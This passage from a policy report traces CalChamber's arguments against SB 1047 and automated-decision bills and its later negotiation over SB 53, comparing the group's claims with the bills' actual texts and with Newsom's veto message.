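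Wiener also overstated how narrow the bill was when he told both Assembly committees that the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophe. At that time, the Attorney General could seek civil penalties for a violation that had harmed nobody, which is why Anthropic asked for the change. Even the final text allowed penalties after lesser injuries or property damage, and it did not require harm for an injunction (a court order to do or stop something).

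### Cloud customers and critical harm

In September, the coalition told Newsom, as it had told the Senate, that cloud companies would have to predict whether a customer meant to "deploy" a covered model. It was still quoting the old wording. The final text said "train", which removed the mismatch in the March wording, and the June committee's summary of the clause had already used that word.

The coalition also argued that the checks violated customers' privacy. Operators would have had to keep payment details and internet addresses. But the coalition did not mention that the final text let operators ask a corporate customer for company contact details instead of information that identified an individual.

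The Chamber's complaint about a "kill switch" was somewhat better supported by the bill's final text than by the June version. The June version would have required cloud operators to be able to shut down resources being used to train a covered model. The final text extended this to any resources a customer was using "to train or operate models", although the duty still applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model.

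The letter also objected that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns. At the June hearing, Bauer-Kahan had said nobody had complained to her directly about the definition. To qualify, a phishing campaign would have had to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and involve either an attack on critical infrastructure or a model committing a serious offence with little human supervision. Otherwise, it could have qualified only under the bill's general clause for other grave harms of comparable severity. The coalition left out these conditions, which made the definition sound as if it covered everyday fraud.

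### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message, he agreed with the coalition that size was a poor measure of risk (Newsom, 2024). He wrote that smaller, specialised models could be at least as dangerous as those the bill covered, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". The coalition had similarly warned that cheaper models could cause critical harm "unchecked".

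This argument could equally support a broader law, since the state might also need to regulate small models if they are dangerous. The coalition never proposed such a law.

Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether people deployed a system in a high-risk setting, relied on it for critical decisions or gave it sensitive data. This was close to the coalition's argument that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI instead of its development. Like the coalition, he was concerned about innovation, and he pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute's work on guidance.

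Newsom disagreed with the coalition about urgency and California's role. The coalition had described AI safety as a global issue that needed federal solutions, and said California had time to be "thoughtful and deliberate". Newsom wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He also rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve". The coalition had not gone that far, since it called efforts to promote AI safety critical, but its claim that no threat was imminent tended toward that view.

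Newsom did not address most of the coalition's detailed objections. He mentioned cloud companies' duties only when summarising the bill, and did not discuss downstream liability, open-source models, shutdown or the definition of critical harm. The coalition had devoted much of its letter to these points, and had misdescribed the bill most often when discussing them.

### How much credit the coalition can claim

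The veto message does match Daylami's letter on size and use, but many others opposed SB 1047 and some made similar arguments. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. According to CalChamber's summary, she supported rules "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Newsom used the same eight words in his veto message. Lofgren had also complained that the bill neglected misinformation, deepfakes and job losses, and Newsom mentioned all three when he praised other AI bills. The shared wording could be a coincidence, but it is closer than any match between the veto message and Daylami's letter.

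Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill, as did OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024). The Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) announced a separate veto request. One signatory, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, also signed Daylami's letter.

These opponents did not all reach their views independently. In *Lies and deception*, a critical account of the campaign against the bill, Lovely describes how Pelosi cited Lofgren and her colleagues along with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and how OpenAI then cited Pelosi. CalChamber publicised Li's and Lofgren's criticisms and quoted Pelosi in the floor alert and the veto request. The group helped spread the opposition, but Newsom could have encountered the same arguments without it.

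He also heard from supporters. According to Fortune (2024), Anthropic told him that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms, although the company still worried about overly broad enforcement. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed the bill, as did SEIU California, a large union.

Daylami's letter to Newsom quoted a warning he had given at Berkeley earlier that year about what could happen "if we over-regulate". The coalition was appealing to a view he had already expressed publicly, and nothing in the veto message shows that its letter changed his mind.

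On the day of the veto, CalChamber's president, Jennifer Barrera, thanked Newsom in a statement and offered to work with him and the Legislature on "the safety and transparency of frontier AI models". Newsom had already promised to work with legislators on a replacement for SB 1047.

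## Automated-decision rules and SB 53, 2023 to 2026

In its letters against SB 1047, the coalition urged legislators to regulate high-risk uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and the state's privacy agency were already trying to regulate one such use, software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or a loan, but CalChamber opposed both efforts.

### AB 331 and AB 2930

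In January 2023, Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 331, which would have required developers and business users of automated decision tools to look for bias and reduce it. In *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan)*, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered this sound policy because these companies knew their own systems best. CalChamber led nineteen trade associations against the bill. In CalChamber's *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Tools* (2023), the coalition agreed that reducing bias was critical, but pointed out that people also make biased decisions.

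AB 331 failed on 1 February 2024. Two weeks later Bauer-Kahan introduced a successor, AB 2930, which left out AB 331's right for individuals to sue. By April a couple of companies or industry groups were working to advance the new bill, as He (2024) reported in *California to consider regulating AI algorithm bias again*.

AB 2930 covered AI systems designed, marketed or modified to make "consequential decisions", or to be a controlling factor in them. These were decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's life in any of 11 fields, including employment, housing, health care and financial services. The bill would have required both developers and users to write a yearly impact assessment describing how the tool worked and whether it might discriminate. Users would also have had to tell people about the tool and, if it alone made the decision, offer another process to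 anyone who asked, where this was "technically feasible".

Ronak Daylami signed *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Tools* (2024), a letter on the Computer and Communications Industry Association's website, for 21 organisations, including insurers, retailers and staffing firms. The coalition repeated its principle that the law should focus on high-risk uses. AB 2930 seems to fit that principle well, since it depended on what a tool decided and not on the underlying model's size or capability. But the coalition argued that the bill's definitions were broad enough to cover low-risk uses too.

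The coalition's main example was weak. In its letter, it asked whether a business that checked its appointment calendar before offering someone an interview would be making a consequential decision with an automated tool. But the definition quoted in the same letter covered only systems that used AI and were specifically developed or modified for such decisions, which excludes an ordinary calendar. The coalition argued more convincingly that the bill would cover tools that only advised a human decision-maker, because "a" controlling factor need not be the only one.

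The principle is harder to reconcile with the coalition's other complaints about scope. The coalition thought it "too rigid" to treat recruitment as consequential by default, although losing a job opportunity is a serious harm. It also said each of the 11 fields was complex enough for a separate law. It suggested focusing on decisions that involved no human, but did not name a field in which it would accept regulation.

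Many of the practical objections were reasonable. The Attorney General, local prosecutors and the Civil Rights Department could each have enforced the bill, and might have interpreted it differently. The bill set fines of up to $25,000 per violation but did not explain how to count violations. The coalition also described a hospital that would have to interrupt emergency treatment to tell patients about a triage tool and let them opt out. The opt-out applied only if the tool made the decision alone and an alternative was feasible, but the duty to notify patients was broader.

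Bauer-Kahan accepted several of these points. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) describes the text of 24 June, which exempted impact assessments from public records requests, tied the definition of discrimination to existing law, and gave companies 45 days to correct a violation. The text exempted companies with fewer than 55 employees, up from fewer than 25, unless their tools affected more than 999 people a year. Before first using a tool, a company could also rely on the developer's assessment if it used the tool as intended and had not modified it.

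The bill's scope, however, moved away from the coalition's position. The bill now covered a tool if it was a "substantial factor", meaning it could change the outcome. It also kept the opt-out and the notices.

In a floor alert on AB 2930, CalChamber and its allies told legislators that they had offered amendments to resolve "the vast majority" of their concerns, a more constructive approach than their campaign against SB 1047. The Legislature nevertheless did not pass the bill, according to CalChamber's *Labor and Technology* (2025).

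In January 2025, CalChamber set out what it would need in a future bill. CalChamber's *Automated Decision-Making Tools* (2025), which gives Daylami as the contact, lists five conditions:

- a narrow scope, limited by technology, type of decision, industry and size of business
- confidentiality for impact assessments
- no additional duties such as opt-outs, individual notices or appeals
- enforcement by the Attorney General alone
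- a ban on separate rules by local governments and state agencies.

A law that met these conditions could still require companies to check their tools for bias, but it would give the people being assessed no right to know about the tools or challenge the results. CalChamber argued that such rights do not make a tool less discriminatory, and that opt-outs could make it more so by changing its training data. That may be true of a tool's overall accuracy, but it does not help a person rejected because of a mistake in their file. CalChamber also called it impossible to explain to each person how a tool had calculated their credit score. Federal law already requires lenders to give their main reasons for refusing credit, which is less than a full explanation but still useful to the applicant.

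Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2025 with AB 1018. In a June letter, CalChamber (2025) and its coalition called the bill a "de-facto restraint on technology" and asked her to exempt businesses with 100 employees or fewer, nearly twice the exemption limit in AB 2930's June text. AB 1018 did not pass before the legislative session ended in 2026.

### The privacy agency's regulations

Proposition 24, which California voters approved in 2020, required the California Privacy Protection Agency to write rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The rules had to cover people's rights to opt out of ADMT and to learn how businesses used it. In March 2024 the agency's board voted 3–2 to advance draft rules on ADMT, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits, and formal rulemaking began that November.

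Daylami spoke for CalChamber at the public hearing on 19 February 2025. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2025), she argued that voters had given the agency only "very specific and narrow authority" over access and opt-out rights, and that the draft rules amounted to general regulation of AI. She also said the draft rewrote the law on advertising. Proposition 24 dealt with advertising based on people's activity across different companies' services, but the draft would also have let people opt out of advertising based on a company's own data.

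Daylami complained that the agency had ignored businesses. It had published draft rules on risk assessments and audits in September 2023 and on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that December, and had released one set of amendments in March 2024. She said it had made no substantive changes in the eight months before formal rulemaking. CalChamber had sent proposed wording with its written comments the day before the hearing, but she still asked the agency to reconsider the whole draft.

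Some criticism came from outside business. Keir Lamont of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, welcomed the agency's decision to limit the rules to systems that "substantially" facilitate a decision, but found that term vague. He also worried that the draft covered the training of systems capable of certain uses, even if nobody intended those uses. This worry was close to CalChamber's complaint that the rules did not focus enough on risk.

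Other speakers cited the agency's own economic assessment, saying the rules would cost $3.5 billion at first and more than $1 billion a year for a decade, and could eliminate 98,000 jobs. These figures covered the whole package, including the cybersecurity audits, so they do not show what the ADMT rules alone would have cost. Whether the agency had the legal authority to make the rules was a separate question.

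Daylami urged the agency not to "get ahead of the legislature and governor" on AI. By then, CalChamber had opposed both of Bauer-Kahan's bills, and it would support a new one only if, among other conditions, the bill prevented state agencies from making their own rules. CalChamber could consistently want elected officials to decide the matter and still dislike particular bills. But if the agency and the Legislature had both followed its advice, California would have had no special rules for these tools until CalChamber and legislators agreed on a narrower bill.

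The agency's board adopted a revised version in July 2025. The final rules apply to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making, and they no longer include the advertising provisions that Daylami had criticised. Businesses gained these important changes after the hearing, but Daylami had asked the agency to abandon the rules.

### SB 53

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom set up a working group of experts to recommend a better approach. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised the bill. In January 2025, CalChamber promised in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to take part in the group's consultations and repeated the veto letter's offer to consider a different measure. It was open to "reasonable safety frameworks that do not regulate the AI systems or models themselves", or to voluntary commitments. It also repeated the false claim that SB 1047 would have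 required guarantees.

The working group published its final report in June 2025, and Senator Scott Wiener used its recommendations to expand SB 53. The bill relied mainly on transparency. It required large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assessed and reduced catastrophic risks, and to follow it, but did not tell them what level of safety to achieve. It kept SB 1047's protections for whistleblowers and its plan for CalCompute. Most of the provisions that the coalition had attacked in 2024 were gone or much weaker:

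| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, text of 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the strictest duties | All developers of covered models | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main safety duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
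| Release of a model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban |
| Full shutdown | Developers had to be able to do it | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Required | No requirement |
| Cloud companies | Had to check certain customers | No duties |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury was imminent |
| Civil penalties | Up to 10 percent of computing costs, then 30 percent | Up to $1 million per violation |

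In July 2025, CalChamber led a coalition that took an "opposed unless amended" position on SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reproduces much of the coalition's letter. This time the coalition made specific requests, and Wiener had granted many of them by September.

The coalition had objected that the Attorney General could change which developers the bill covered. Wiener removed this power and instead asked the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the Legislature each year. The coalition found the bill's overlapping definitions of danger confusing, and he merged two of them. He also excluded information that was already public and harm that a model had not materially contributed to. Developers could now use their existing model cards (published descriptions of a model) as transparency reports, and no longer had to describe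 their safety procedures "in specific detail". Wiener went further than the coalition's letter by removing whistleblower protection for contractors. The letter had objected to defining contractors as employees, but had suggested a separate term that would cover both groups.

Wiener also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had added in July, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In a second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the committee attributed these and the other changes to "opposition concerns". It did not say which opponents had secured which change, and the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group had also opposed the bill. Still, the close match between the changes and CalChamber's requests is better evidence of its influence than anything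 in the history of SB 1047.

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet thanked Wiener for the improvements in September but kept their position. They still wanted a guarantee that developers would not be responsible for models that others had substantially modified, more flexibility in reporting incidents, and 60 days to correct violations.

The coalition mainly argued that the bill should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size. It had some good evidence from the working group, which had warned against thresholds based on company size because small companies could build risky models, and had given the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The privacy committee had added a revenue threshold anyway, to protect startups. But the coalition was wrong to say that the bill applied only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. Smaller developers whose models passed the computing threshold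 still had to report serious incidents, publish basic information about their models and protect whistleblowers.

In July the coalition had also warned, as it had about SB 1047, that the computing threshold could soon become obsolete. SB 53 kept the same figure, so its duties for new frontier models do not seem to apply to the 2026 Claude models that Kaplan said fell below it. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027.

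Some of the coalition's other objections were weaker. It called a $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive, but $1 million was the maximum, and the fine depended on how serious the violation was. It said quarterly reports on the risks of models used inside a company were unnecessary, although the bill let developers propose another reasonable schedule. It also argued that existing law protected whistleblowers who reported illegal acts. But the working group had pointed out that a company could take a serious risk, or break its own safety policy, without doing anything illegal.

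Anthropic supported SB 53. It told the committee that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many other leading developers already did, and would prevent companies from weakening their safety programmes to compete.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. CalChamber had partly honoured the offer in its veto letter by negotiating over a replacement and helping to shape it. But it did not support SB 53 before the final votes, even though the bill imposed no technical standards on models and came close to the kind of framework it had said it could accept. By then CalChamber objected mainly to the bill's details and no longer to the idea of a California law.

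### The federal alternative

The coalition had preferred federal action throughout its campaign against SB 1047, and in January 2025 CalChamber suggested that California might build on new standards from the federal AI Safety Institute. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI that month. In June, his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

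Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, a power that SB 1047's Frontier Model Division would not have had. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for harm their models caused others through unintended actions.

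CalChamber's list of Daylami's articles shows that it had also joined the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in calling for a federal framework to replace a "patchwork" of state rules. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so they would not give CalChamber the uniform rules it wanted. SB 53 offers a limited alternative by letting the state's Office of Emergency Services recognise federal rules at least as strict as the bill's own, which could spare developers from meeting both.

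### CalChamber's positions in 2026

In April 2026, CalChamber (2026) added five AI bills to the "Cost Drivers" in its Affordability Agenda, an annual list of bills that it expects to raise or lower costs. Its president, Jennifer Barrera, said they took "the wrong approach toward the development and use of artificial intelligence". They dealt mostly with particular uses, such as health care, utilities and employment. CalChamber's *2026 Cost Drivers* (2026) also lists AB 1018 and SB 947, a bill on automated decisions about employees, and gives the outcome of each:

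| Bill | Subject | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1018 | Impact assessments for automated decisions | Did not pass |
| AB 1979 | AI tools in health facilities | Signed; CalChamber became neutral after amendments |
| AB 2027 | Workplace technology | Held in committee |
| AB 2575 | Disclosure and liability for AI in health care | Vetoed |
| SB 947 | Automated decisions to discipline or dismiss employees | Signed in a narrower form; CalChamber still opposed it |
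| SB 951 | Notice of job losses caused by technology | Signed in a narrower form; CalChamber still opposed it |
| SB 1011 | Automated systems at utilities | Moved to the inactive file |

In 2024 the coalition said that fields such as employment and health care were complex enough to need laws of their own. When legislators proposed such laws in 2026, CalChamber initially opposed them too. So although it favored regulating uses of AI in principle, it did not reliably support bills that did so. But it was willing to negotiate, and dropped its opposition to AB 1979 after legislators relaxed the bill's rules on oversight and liability.

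CalChamber had also sponsored an AI bill in 2024, AB 2876, which promoted AI literacy in California schools. Newsom signed it that September.
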